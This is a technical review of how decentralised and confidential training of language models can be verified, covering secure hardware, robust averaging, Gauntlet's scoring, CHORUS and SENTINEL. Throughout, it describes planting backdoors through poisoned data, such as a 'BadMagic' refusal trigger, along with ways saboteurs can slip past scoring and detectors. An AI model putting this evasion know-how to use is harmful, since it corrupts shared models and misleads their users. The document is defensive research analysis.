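On current GPUs the slowdown is small, at least for inference. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Much of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, and a busy GPU spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200.

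In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report a performance loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 when the software is well configured. Standard set-ups lost 30–40%, which they blame on avoidable settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, which likely has an interest in a low figure, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. They also found that encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a separate slowdown, which grows with the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging data. Large training runs exchange a lot of data, so the inference figures may not apply to them.

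### A secure processor that rechecks ordinary GPUs

Many GPUs, including the A100 and the RTX 4090, have no TEE. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a design that pairs such a GPU with a secure CPU, which many servers already have. The CPU is too slow to do the training, so it rechecks randomly chosen steps.

They built it for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. The training program caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to their sum. The noise makes the model worse, so a company might be tempted to leave it out and still claim to protect privacy.

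At each step the GPU computes the capped gradients, averages them and commits to the result. The secure processor uses a secret random draw to decide whether to check the step, but only after the GPU has committed. It checks a tenth of the steps by recomputing the gradient itself. It also chooses the noise and keeps the official copy of the model. Training continues while the checks run, but the processor certifies the final model only if every check passes.

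Because the GPU and the processor round differently, the design has to tolerate small discrepancies, which a cheat could exploit at every step. The processor therefore adds up these discrepancies and stops the run if the total exceeds a set limit. If a discrepancy is unusually large, the processor repeats the calculation in 64-bit precision before deciding. Ge and colleagues calculate that, with 95% probability, the tolerated errors add up to no more than about 9.5 times the largest gradient that a single step allows.

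Rechecking 10% of the steps made training take 4.4–14.9% longer than unchecked private training across eight combinations of language task and model. Running everything inside the secure processor would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long, based on extrapolation from a few steps. Rechecking 15% of the steps raised the overhead to as much as 30%, because the processor couldn't keep up with the largest model.

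The spot-check formula gives a company that falsifies 50 steps a 99.5% chance of getting caught. Ge and colleagues tested several ways of using up to 50 false steps to improve the model and found little benefit, so a company that cares only about quality has little reason to try. A single false step still escapes 90% of the time, which matters if the aim is to plant a backdoor or expose one person's data. Ge and colleagues used one GPU and models of at most a few hundred million parameters, and they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. Large models have much bigger gradients to send to the processor and take much longer to recheck, so these percentages may not hold for them.

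### Secure hardware in someone's home

Researchers have published physical attacks on secure hardware, and Intel and AMD have replied that their protections aren't designed to stop someone with physical access to the machine. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly worries about other customers or network intruders. Data centres also have locks, cameras and access records, and an employee who wanted to tamper with a server would have to get past colleagues. An inspector can visit and seal the cabinets.

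In a decentralised network, the person with physical access to a machine is often someone the verifier distrusts. The owner of a home node can open the machine in private, take as long as they need, and keep any payment for work the node didn't do. Nobody can realistically inspect hundreds of homes. An owner who extracted a chip's signing key could use it to vouch for false results, or for nodes that don't exist, until someone noticed and revoked the key.

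Home nodes also tend to lack the necessary security hardware. Most of the consumer graphics cards that make slicing a model attractive have no TEE, and the secure processors that Ge and colleagues rely on are server parts. The nodes in Covenant-72B had B200s, which do support attestation. But a verifier can't tell from a B200's signature whether the chip is in a guarded building or a garage, and would have to establish that some other way before giving the signature much weight.

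## Checking training when every node holds the whole model

A verifier who can't rely on secure hardware has to judge each node by what it uploads, which under data parallelism is its pseudo-gradient. In the Covenant-72B training run, nodes uploaded about two dozen pseudo-gradients each round. A program called the validator scored them and selected which to average into the shared model, without observing how the nodes had computed them.

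### Prescribed work and useful work

The verifier can check whether a node did exactly the work it was assigned, or whether its contribution improves the model. Rerunning the node's steps shows whether it did the assigned work, but this check also rejects contributions from owners who do extra work, such as training on additional text.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) chose to check usefulness in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. Their system, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own token. In its first live run, anyone could help train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. The organisers supplied a script that trained on about 400,000 tokens per node per round, and participants could change it. During the first half of the run, the model improved faster per round than one trained conventionally on that amount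 of text. Some participants had probably processed more text than the script required or found better settings.

The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what data the model was trained on. The estimate for the whole run is 100 to 200 billion tokens, and the organisers can't narrow it down because they didn't control what participants processed. A usefulness check therefore verifies neither execution integrity nor most of the claim about data. It also makes sabotage somewhat harder to detect, because an owner who mixes poisoned documents into the assigned text looks much like one who has added more data in good faith.

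### Averaging when one value is bad

A network can limit the damage from bad contributions by changing how it combines them, without deciding which nodes are dishonest. Suppose five nodes each submit a change to the same weight. Four honest nodes submit 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, and the fifth node submits −20.

- The mean is (1.0 + 1.2 + 1.3 + 1.5 − 20) / 5 = −3.0.
- The median, the middle value in order of size, is 1.2.
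- A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is (1.0 + 1.2 + 1.3) / 3 = 1.17.

The honest nodes alone would have averaged 1.25. The plain mean moves the weight in the wrong direction, and the fifth owner can set the mean to any number m by submitting 5m − 5. The median and the trimmed mean stay close to the honest average.

Both have a breaking point. Three dishonest nodes out of five can set the median wherever they like, and two extreme values on the same side are enough to defeat this trimmed mean. Colluding owners can also do without extreme values. Suppose one person controls the node that sent −20 and the node that sent 1.5, and now submits 1.0 from both:

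| | One node submits −20 | Two nodes submit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All five values | −20, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 |
| Average of the honest nodes | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| Mean of all five | −3.0 | 1.10 |
| Median | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.17 | 1.07 |

The median, which did best against the extreme value, is now furthest from the honest average. A search for outliers can't find the colluders, because an honest node submitted the same number. The shift is small, but Covenant-72B had about 6,190 rounds, and small pushes in the same direction could add up. The honest nodes' training would counteract pushes that made the model worse on ordinary text, but not pushes that affected only inputs with a secret trigger.

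In Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues limit the size of each node's contribution as a whole by scaling contributions relative to their median norm. The norm, the usual measure of size, is the square root of the sum of the squared values. If five contributions have norms of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, scaling to the median shrinks the last one by a factor of 50. Taking a separate median for each weight would have been difficult, because each node sends only one value in 64 and the rest count as zero. With 17 contributions, the median for a weight is zero unless at least nine nodes send a value for it, so most weights would rarely change.

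The 1.2-billion-parameter run used a similar rule that gave every contribution the same norm. According to the 2025 paper, this greatly reduced the effect of faulty nodes and didn't slow training in a simulation where everyone cooperated. Such rules limit how far a contribution can move the model but don't limit its direction, so a saboteur with one of 17 places still supplies about 6% of every update.

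### When honest data looks like misconduct

Robust averaging discounts unusual values, including those from honest nodes. Suppose the fifth node in the example belongs to a hospital, and its value for the weight is −2 because its records are full of drug names that don't appear in the other nodes' data. The five numbers alone don't distinguish the hospital from a saboteur. Taking the median discards the hospital's value, and the model loses what it would have learned from those records.

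*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm this confusion can do. The paper tests AlignIns, a filter that rejects contributions whose direction or pattern of signs differs from the rest, on 16 nodes with deliberately uneven data. AlignIns rejected 34–37% of honest contributions and still missed between 3% and 25% of the attacker's. Small group size also contributes to the false rejections, because the filter rejects anything more than one standard deviation from the median, and the furthest value in a small group is nearly always that far away. The researchers also had to adapt AlignIns from its original design, for a central server that receives every contribution, to nodes that receive contributions from only three neighbours. The figures are therefore good evidence against filtering by outliers in small groups,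 but they don't isolate the effect of unusual data.

Gauntlet largely avoids the problem by giving every node text from the same pool, so honest contributions should be similar in size. A group of hospitals can't do this, since they want to train together precisely because they can't pool their records.

### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

Gauntlet combines cheap checks on many nodes with an expensive test of a few. In Covenant-72B, the validator runs the cheap checks on every participant. The 2025 paper describes them in more detail. A node must upload its contribution within a set time window and in the right format. It also sends two values from each of the model's weight matrices so that the validator can tell whether its copy is up to date:

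sync score = (average difference from the validator's values) / α

In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each update moved every weight by the same amount, α, so the score roughly counted how many updates a node had missed. A node failed if it was more than three updates behind. Each failure multiplied part of the node's overall score by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut that part by about two thirds. Covenant-72B's updates vary in size, so a score like this couldn't count missed updates in the same way.

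**Loss before and after.** For a random subset of nodes, the validator measures whether the contribution helps:

loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model, Δ is the node's contribution, D is a small random batch of text, and L is the model's loss on that text. The step size β is smaller than the one used in training, because a single contribution is noisier than an average of many. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the node scores 0.004. A contribution that damages the model scores below zero.

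**Assigned and unassigned text.** Every node can download the others' contributions, so an owner could copy a good one, or register twice and submit the same work under both names. To discourage this, the network assigns each node its own text for the round. The validator calculates the loss score on that text and on text the node wasn't assigned. Training usually helps most on the text it used, so an honest node's contribution should do better on its assigned text, while a copied one should do about equally well on both.

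A single comparison is unreliable, so the validator keeps a running average, counting +1 when the model improves more on the assigned text and −1 when it doesn't. A node that passes 80% of the time averages about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a copier that passes half the time averages near zero.

A node's loss score can vary a lot from round to round, even when the node does the same thing each time. The order of the nodes within a round is more informative, so the validator uses it to build a lasting ranking with OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. In simulations, the ratings soon separated a node that trained on twice as much text from an ordinary node, and an ordinary node from one that had fallen three rounds behind.

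The validator multiplies this rating by the running average from the text comparison to get each node's score. Updates from the highest-scoring nodes are then averaged with equal weight, using up to 15 nodes in the earlier run and 20 in Covenant-72B. In the earlier run, payment rose with the square of a node's lead over the lowest score, so a node with twice the lead earned four times as much. This was meant to make one strong node with ten GPUs more profitable than ten weak nodes.

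Neither paper on Gauntlet reports how much computation the validator uses, but it can be estimated roughly. Suppose each loss measurement uses as much text as a node processes in one of its 30 steps. Scoring a node takes four measurements, because the validator measures the loss before and after applying the node's contribution, on both kinds of text. Each measurement is only a forward pass, which needs about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is 4/3 of a step, or 4.4% of the node's work in that round. Scoring five nodes per round, as in the earlier run, would add about 1.3% to the computation of 17 contributors. Rerunning the work of those five instead would add 29%. The validator also has to hold the entire model and download about 2 gigabytes for every contribution it tests.

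In the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two remaining risks. A node can send one harmful contribution before its score falls, and it can misbehave in ways the scoring doesn't detect. A backdoor could go undetected because the loss on the validator's batches barely changes if the trigger never appears in them. A node's owner can also train on the assigned text, add some poisoned documents, and still pass the comparison of assigned and unassigned text.

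### What Covenant-72B's results show

Covenant-72B trained almost entirely on web text from a public collection called DCLM. The last 14.2 billion tokens, just over 1% of the total, were a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues then compared the model with two conventionally trained ones of similar size and with INTELLECT-1:

| Accuracy, % | Covenant-72B | K2, 65 billion | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1, 10 billion |
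|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |

Covenant-72B is roughly level with K2 and slightly behind LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. Its lead on MMLU comes from the final mixture. Before that phase it scored 62.5%, below both. Covenant AI later fine-tuned a chat version outside the network. It followed instructions better than K2's chat model (64.7% against 45.5% on a standard test) but did worse on school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%). In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judged that people would have been pleased with the model in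 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

These results show that strangers can train a large model together without ruining it, which many people doubted. They are weaker evidence that the screening works. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted a contribution in each round and the network used 16.9, leaving out 31%. The cap of 20 would have excluded some good contributions, so the 31% isn't a rejection rate. If exactly 24.4 nodes had been active throughout, the cap would explain 4.4 of the 7.5 unused contributions and failed checks the other 3.1. Nobody tested Gauntlet by planting known saboteurs in the run, so the good result may mean that the screening worked or only that few people attacked.

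The benchmarks also can't rule out that a participant altered the model's behaviour, because their questions are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. Lidin and colleagues report no test for hidden behaviour, but they published the final weights and intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can use these to run such tests and, if they find a backdoor, to narrow down when it appeared.

### Who controls the validator

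Everyone in a Gauntlet run depends on the validator's choices. Bittensor lets several validators score the nodes, requires each to put up a deposit, and combines their scores to set the payments. But in the 2025 version, only the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of nodes whose contributions would be averaged and the checkpoints that newcomers loaded. Its operator could have favoured their own nodes or given newcomers altered weights. The contributions sat in storage that all participants could read, so others could have caught some of this, but only by repeating the scoring themselves.

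The network's owners may also have power over a run. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that was supposed to have no central authority. Both men co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* lists suspended token payments to Covenant's projects and withdrawn moderation rights among the allegations, and notes that nobody had independently confirmed them at the time. The allegations concern the network's governance, not Gauntlet's scoring, but if they are true, good scores don't guarantee that a contributor gets paid.

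The remaining community renamed Covenant's part of the network Teutonic and planned to train a model with 1 trillion parameters, about fourteen times as many as Covenant-72B, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). At a Bittensor conference in September 2026, another team, Chutes, announced a training run for a model with 8 billion parameters on consumer RTX 5090 cards. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release, gives the team's reported cost of $6,500 but doesn't describe how the team screened contributions.

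### Neighbours who pool their evidence

Biswas and colleagues look for hidden behaviour directly. Their system, CHORUS, is for organisations that fine-tune a model together without a central server. Every node holds the same fixed pretrained model and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights (about 80 megabytes). After each round, each node sends its adapter to its neighbours and averages theirs with its own.

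The main experiments used 16 nodes with three neighbours each, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and two sets of instructions whose topics were spread unevenly across the nodes. One attacker planted a backdoor by putting the word "BadMagic" into 15% or 30% of its training examples and replacing their answers with a refusal. With no defence, the attacker's neighbours ended up refusing 48–63% of harmless requests that contained the word, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. In one setting, the backdoor hardly showed for about ten rounds and then spread quickly, so a defence that starts only once the backdoor is visible may come too late.

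The backdoor also barely changed ordinary performance. In that setting, the loss on clean text was 1.236 with no defence and 1.239 when the researchers removed exactly the attacker's adapters. The difference was at most 0.011 across all four combinations of model and data, so a loss check like Gauntlet's would have had very little to detect.

CHORUS instead prompts each adapter it receives and studies the response, using two tests.

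In the **refusal probe**, the receiving node writes a prompt with three sample questions and answers. One sample question contains a random word, such as "Placid", and its answer is a refusal. The prompt ends with a new request that contains the same word. A backdoored adapter is far more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, even though that word isn't the attacker's trigger. The node tries 30 such prompts and flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of them. All the nodes that received the adapter then share their scores and reject it if a majority flagged it.

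**The phrase test.** A backdoored adapter has memorised its refusal, so the nodes try to recover the wording. They give the adapter prompts in which every sample answer is helpful, collect phrases that keep recurring in its responses, and pool them. Each node then measures how much more probable a phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as a sample answer:

movability = log-probability per token with the phrase shown − log-probability per token without it

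Showing a model the phrase makes the phrase much more likely if the model hasn't memorised it, but changes little if it has. The node divides the received adapter's movability by its own adapter's and rejects the sender if the ratio is below 0.1. In one case, the attacker's refusal had a movability of 1.07 on the receiver's adapter and −0.08 on the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07. A dishonest receiver can add phrases to the pool but can't change another node's measurements.

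Across the four combinations, with three runs of each, CHORUS rejected all of the attacker's adapters in every round. The attacker's neighbours refused at most 2.2% of triggered requests on average, about as few as when the researchers removed exactly the attacker's adapters. CHORUS wrongly rejected 0.1–4.7% of honest adapters. In the setting where the researchers tried the two tests separately, the refusal probe found 90.3% of the attacker's adapters and the phrase test found 91.8%, so CHORUS needed both to catch them all. The probe works from the start but weakens as the attacker's adapter memorises its refusal, while the phrase test needs a few rounds to collect phrases.

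Uneven data also makes attackers harder to distinguish from honest nodes in these behavioural tests. In a smaller trial with eight nodes and five different probe words, the attacker's adapter refused 73–87% of probe prompts when all nodes had similar data, and an honest one refused 3–13%. With uneven data, the ranges were 43–53% and 10–20%. The threshold of 25% still separated them, but the smallest gap between attacker and honest node shrank from 60 percentage points to 23. In the runs used to examine the phrase test, no attacker's ratio exceeded 0.024 and no honest ratio fell below 0.110, just above the limit of 0.1.

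CHORUS made training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long, mostly because generating text to recover the phrases is slow. The extra messages added only about 400 bytes per adapter.

The results so far cover only backdoors that cause refusals. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, worded differently each time, would probably leave no refusals to count and no fixed phrase to recover. Biswas and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the probe words and trained against the refusal probe. By round 15 the attacker's adapter could pass the probe, but the phrase test still caught it. They didn't test an attacker who trains against the phrase test.

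CHORUS also assumes that every node has mostly honest neighbours, so a node with three neighbours can tolerate one that is dishonest. If one person controlled a tenth of a large network and the links were random, about 3% of nodes would have at least two dishonest neighbours. Those neighbours could outvote the remaining one on the refusal probe, to protect a backdoored adapter or to get an honest one rejected.

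The same tests would be harder to use during a run like Covenant-72B. They need a model that can already follow instructions, which a model early in training can't do. They also compare finished adapters, where an attacker's backdoor is already complete. A pseudo-gradient from 30 steps might contain only a trace of the backdoor, too weak to change any answer until many rounds of averaging had built it up.

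## Checking training when each node holds only a slice

When a model is split into slices, as Pluralis-8B was, each node mostly sends activations to the next slice and error signals to the one before. Other nodes use these numbers within seconds, so a false value does its damage long before anyone scores a finished contribution. There has been little research on this problem. *Go With The Flow* (September 2025), which describes a way to keep such training running when nodes drop out, called work on malicious nodes "non-existent". It overlooked *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, in which Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested both an attack and a defence. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis (2026) have since reported a much larger set of tests in *SENTINEL*.

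### Why averaging doesn't protect the messages

Under data parallelism, five nodes that report a change to the same weight give five estimates of one number, so taking the median makes sense. Nodes that hold successive slices of a model compute different things, so their outputs can't be combined this way. Nodes with copies of the same slice produce comparable activations, but from different pieces of text, and Lu and colleagues point out that activations vary more with the text than gradients do. The median of those activations would also be no use to the next node, because it needs the activations for the specific text it is processing.

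The copies of a slice still periodically average their weights or gradients, and robust averaging can protect that exchange. But a node that does the averaging can lie about the result. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy from Macrocosmos, a company that built its system for Bittensor. The network cuts the slice's weights into as many pieces as there are pairs of nodes, and the two nodes in each pair independently average the same piece. With 50 nodes there are 1,225 pairs. Honest nodes disagree only with liars, so a node that disagrees with nearly everyone can be identified as a liar. If five nodes drop out, the network loses only the ten pieces for which both nodes are missing, which is less than 1% of the weights.

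None of this helps if a node averages honestly but sends false activations to the next slice.

### How one node's error becomes another's

Suppose a verifier knows roughly what each of four slices normally produces and raises an alarm when a value is off by more than 0.5. Each slice triples any error in its input. The owner of the node with slice 2 adds an error of 0.2, and the other nodes are honest.

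| Slice | Error in the input | Error in the output | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 (dishonest) | 0 | 0.2 | no |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | yes |

The verifier accuses two honest nodes and clears the dishonest one. The last node also uses the bad activations to calculate the loss and the error signal it sends back. As a result, all four nodes, including the one before the dishonest node, compute bad gradients for their own weights. When they next average with other copies of their slices, they pass the mistake on to those copies. A false error signal does less harm because it affects only the slices before the node that sent it.

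Lu and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning models of 345 million to 7 billion parameters across six machines. In half the steps, a machine holding a middle slice of the model sent its activations with the signs reversed. The perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model rose from 35 to 185 on scientific abstracts and from 53 to 2,435 on web text. When they attacked only 30% of steps, the results were erratic, and some attacked models did better than the untouched one. They suspect the untouched models were overfitting, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

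### Doing the work twice

The most direct defence is for each node to repeat the previous node's work. In the design by Lu and colleagues, every node also stores the layers of the previous slice. Node 3 receives node 2's output together with the input that node 2 claims to have used, runs slice 2 itself, and compares its result with node 2's. Node 2 could send a false input along with the output that follows from it, so node 1 also sends its output directly to node 3.

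If node 3 raises an alarm, any of three nodes could be at fault. Node 1 may have sent different numbers to its two recipients, node 2 may have computed wrongly, or node 3 may have raised a false alarm. If all messages go through a trusted server, the server can check what node 1 sent, which narrows the fault to node 2 or node 3. The server can then bypass both nodes' slices for that step and continue training.

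With this defence, the attacked GPT-2 model reached a perplexity of 19 on the abstracts. That is better than the 35 it reached without an attack, probably because skipping slices happened to reduce overfitting. The test therefore shows that the defence prevents a collapse, but gives little evidence of how it affects a well-tuned run.

Repeating every computation halves the amount of training that the same machines can do. In an example from Dolatabadi and colleagues, 160 of 320 nodes train and the other 160 only recheck. They calculated, rather than measured, that this would reduce throughput from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second. They credit duplication with catching every fault they tested. It should catch quiet faults as well as disruptive ones, as long as the checking node is honest, has the right weights and gets nearly the same numbers from its own chip.

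### Checking at random

Quinque and colleagues avoid most of this work through random checks. A validator picks a node, secretly follows it between two synchronisations, and reruns part of its forward and backward passes. It compares the results by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The network pays nodes for each backward pass they complete.

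The spot-check formula applies here too, so this works against owners who skip a lot of work, but it may be too slow against sabotage. Suppose validators can follow a tenth of the nodes in each 20-minute period. They would take ten periods on average, or more than three hours, to reach a particular node. In the tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues, some attacks damaged the model within a few steps. The network could go back to a checkpoint from before the damage, but it would lose the work since then and would still have to find the node responsible.

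Quinque and colleagues propose finding dishonest nodes by comparing losses. Each sample passes through one randomly chosen node per slice, so a node that spoils its samples will have a higher average loss than its peers. They simulated five slices with five nodes each, a normal loss of 4.5, and dishonest nodes that raise the loss by 10%. If one node were dishonest, its samples would average 4.95. Nodes on the other slices share a fifth of their samples with it, so they would average 4.59. Honest nodes on its own slice share no samples with it and would stay at 4.50. Losses in the simulation vary by about 0.2 from sample to sample, so a few dozen samples per node would be enough to identify the dishonest one.

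This has worked only in that toy simulation, which involved no actual model, and Macrocosmos left it out of its first release. It relies on honest reports of the loss and on dishonest nodes in different slices not colluding.

### Watching every message

SENTINEL checks every message without repeating any of the work. It places a trusted verifier between slices to compare each node's output with that slice's recent outputs. In networks like Pluralis's, the coordinating program already relays every message, so it can also do the checking.

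For every slice, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × mean of the latest activations from that slice's nodes

It keeps another running average for the error signals. Dolatabadi and colleagues set β to 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for error signals, so the averages follow the model as it changes but don't jump with each batch of text. When they instead compared nodes only with the current step's average, 77% of the accusations were false and the model's loss ended at 6.25 instead of 3.83.

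Suppose the running average is (2, −1, 4, 1), although a real one has thousands of values. An honest node sends (2.2, −0.8, 3.6, 1.2) and a dishonest one sends (2.2, −0.8, −3.6, 1.2). The verifier measures the distance from the average in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference is 0.25 for the honest node and 2.05 for the dishonest one.
- The sign-flip ratio is the share of values with the opposite sign. It is 0 for the honest node and 25% for the dishonest one.
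- The normalised Euclidean distance rescales both lists to the same mean and spread before averaging the squared differences, so it responds to the pattern of the numbers more than to their size.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the values onto random directions and measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other.

A node fails if any of the four is out of range.

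**Setting the limit.** The verifier works out the normal range from the distances of accepted messages over the last 100 steps. Suppose a quarter of them are below 0.20, half are below 0.24 and three quarters are below 0.28. The interquartile range is 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08. The verifier flags a message when

|distance − median| ≥ k × interquartile range

With k = 1.5, the limit is 0.12 on either side of the median, so the verifier accepts distances between 0.12 and 0.36. The honest node's distance of 0.25 passes, and the dishonest node's 2.05 fails.

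If honest distances followed a bell curve, this limit would flag about 4% of honest messages. The verifier therefore raises k in steps of, say, 10% until the share of recent honest distances outside the range falls below a target such as 1%. Three increases would bring k to about 2.0 and widen the range to 0.08–0.40. If false alarms become much rarer than the target, the verifier lowers k.

**Errors from upstream.** When a verifier flags a message, it signals the verifiers further along the chain to ignore anomalies in that batch, so that they don't blame honest nodes. During the backward pass, the affected nodes receive the running average of earlier error signals instead of those calculated from the bad batch. They keep working and can't detect that anything has happened.

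This protects the honest nodes only if the verifier catches the error where it starts. In the four-slice example, the dishonest node's error of 0.2 was within the limit, so nobody would warn the next verifier, and the node with slice 3 would still get the blame.

**Counting violations.** Partly for this reason, a node can fail a few times before the network bans it. Each ordinary violation adds one to a counter, and the network bans the node when the counter reaches five. A distance more than 100 times the limit leads to an immediate ban. After 100 clean steps in a row, the counter goes down by one. The network would therefore never ban a node that misbehaves mildly once every 101 steps, although the verifier would still replace the error signals from those batches.

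### How well it works

Dolatabadi and colleagues mostly trained a Llama-3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, with 16 slices and eight copies of each, for 5,000 steps. In the basic tests, two of the eight nodes on each slice open to attack were dishonest. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accused nodes that were dishonest) with recall (the share of dishonest nodes that the system accused):

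F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are some of the results on one of their three collections of web text:

| What dishonest nodes sent | F1, % | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations that were all zero | 100 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94.1 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with added noise | 88.0 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
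| Error signals from 100 steps earlier | 100 | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Error signals with all signs reversed | 0 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Error signals with 1% of signs reversed | 0 | 3.99 | 3.98 |

A model guessing at random among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.76. SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model, usually within about six steps.

The paper's introduction claims F1 scores consistently above 90%, but detection reached that level for only 16 of the 24 attacks in this set. F1 was between 85% and 89% for four others and zero for the remaining four. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm. These attacks do much less harm than the detected ones, but a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 means about 19% higher perplexity, which is worth preventing.

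With mixed attacks and three of every eight nodes dishonest, the F1 score was 87.8%. The precision and recall correspond to catching 36 of 39 dishonest nodes and wrongly accusing seven honest ones. Using only one of the four distances gave F1 scores between 56% and 79%.

Results on larger models were less consistent. The largest had 4 billion parameters, divided among 176 workers. SENTINEL detected 69% of the dishonest workers, with an F1 score of 79.6%, and the final loss was 0.05 higher than in an undisturbed run. False alarms were worst on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. When dishonest workers sent old activations, SENTINEL had a recall of 100% but a precision of only 37.5%. Flagging every worker on those slices would have given the same score, since 37.5% of them were dishonest. The researchers say they did little tuning for this model.

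The 176 workers were also simulated on eight GPUs in one place. A simulation can test the statistics, but not a network of unreliable machines. But one experiment used 128 separate cloud machines, with 32 coordinating programs acting as verifiers. Every node the verifiers flagged was dishonest, but they missed a quarter of the dishonest nodes in one test and a third in another, for F1 scores of 85.7% and 80%. Training continued normally in both tests but broke down without SENTINEL.

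### What the convergence guarantee covers

Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove a result about how much harm small changes can do. Training has settled when the gradient is zero, meaning that no small change to the weights would lower the loss. They show that after T steps the average squared size of the gradient is at most

a/T + b × ζ² + c × σ²

where a, b and c depend on the training settings, σ² is the ordinary noise from sampling text, and ζ is the largest error that dishonest nodes can cause in the gradient. The first term vanishes in a long run and the others remain. The size of ζ is

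ζ = γ × G × τ / (L × (1 + γ))

Here γ is the share of dishonest nodes on a slice, τ is the detection limit, L is how strongly the distance responds to a change in the activations, and G is how much the later slices amplify that change. A stricter limit therefore lets training settle closer to a zero gradient.

The bound can be very loose, because G is the product of the amplification factors of all the later slices. If each of 14 later slices doubled an error, G would be more than 16,000. Early slices are therefore the most dangerous for an attacker to hold.

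The proof also has a gap. It shows that a node can escape detection if its change is smaller than τ / (L × (1 + γ)), but the guarantee requires showing that every larger change gets caught. In the example above, a node could send (1.8, −1.2, 4.4, 0.8). These numbers have a mean absolute difference from the running average of 0.25, the same as the honest node's, and no signs are reversed, but they differ from the correct numbers by 0.5 on average. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every change that a verifier might miss.

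### What SENTINEL takes for granted

The verifiers have to be honest, since a dishonest one could ban good nodes and protect bad ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the network's operator to run them. They price a verifier at about $0.15 an hour and a GPU machine for the 4-billion-parameter model at $1.21. With one verifier for every four GPU machines, as in the test on separate machines, the verifiers would add about 3% to the rental bill. But an operator who relays and judges every message has a great deal of control over the run.

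The verifiers also need a period of honest training to establish what is normal. In the tests this lasted 1,000 steps, and starting verification earlier produced many false accusations. The researchers suggest that the operator first train alone on a complete set of slices. For a model with 40 slices, the operator would run 40 nodes and then let in 280 from the public. This rules out a network with no operator, or one whose operator can't afford to run the whole model. The operator could also use those 40 machines to replay some of the public nodes' work, up to about one batch in seven if the machines did nothing else.

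Trusted nodes must also hold the first and last slices, because whoever holds them could corrupt the text or the loss. In the experiments, the nodes holding the first slice and the last two were honest. In a model with only seven slices, like Pluralis-8B, the operator would have to run two of them even if only the first and last needed trusted nodes.

The method requires that fewer than half the nodes on each slice be dishonest. If a verifier flags more than half of them at once, it treats this as a natural change in training, clears the flags and updates its baseline. A dishonest majority would therefore set the baseline for judging the other nodes.

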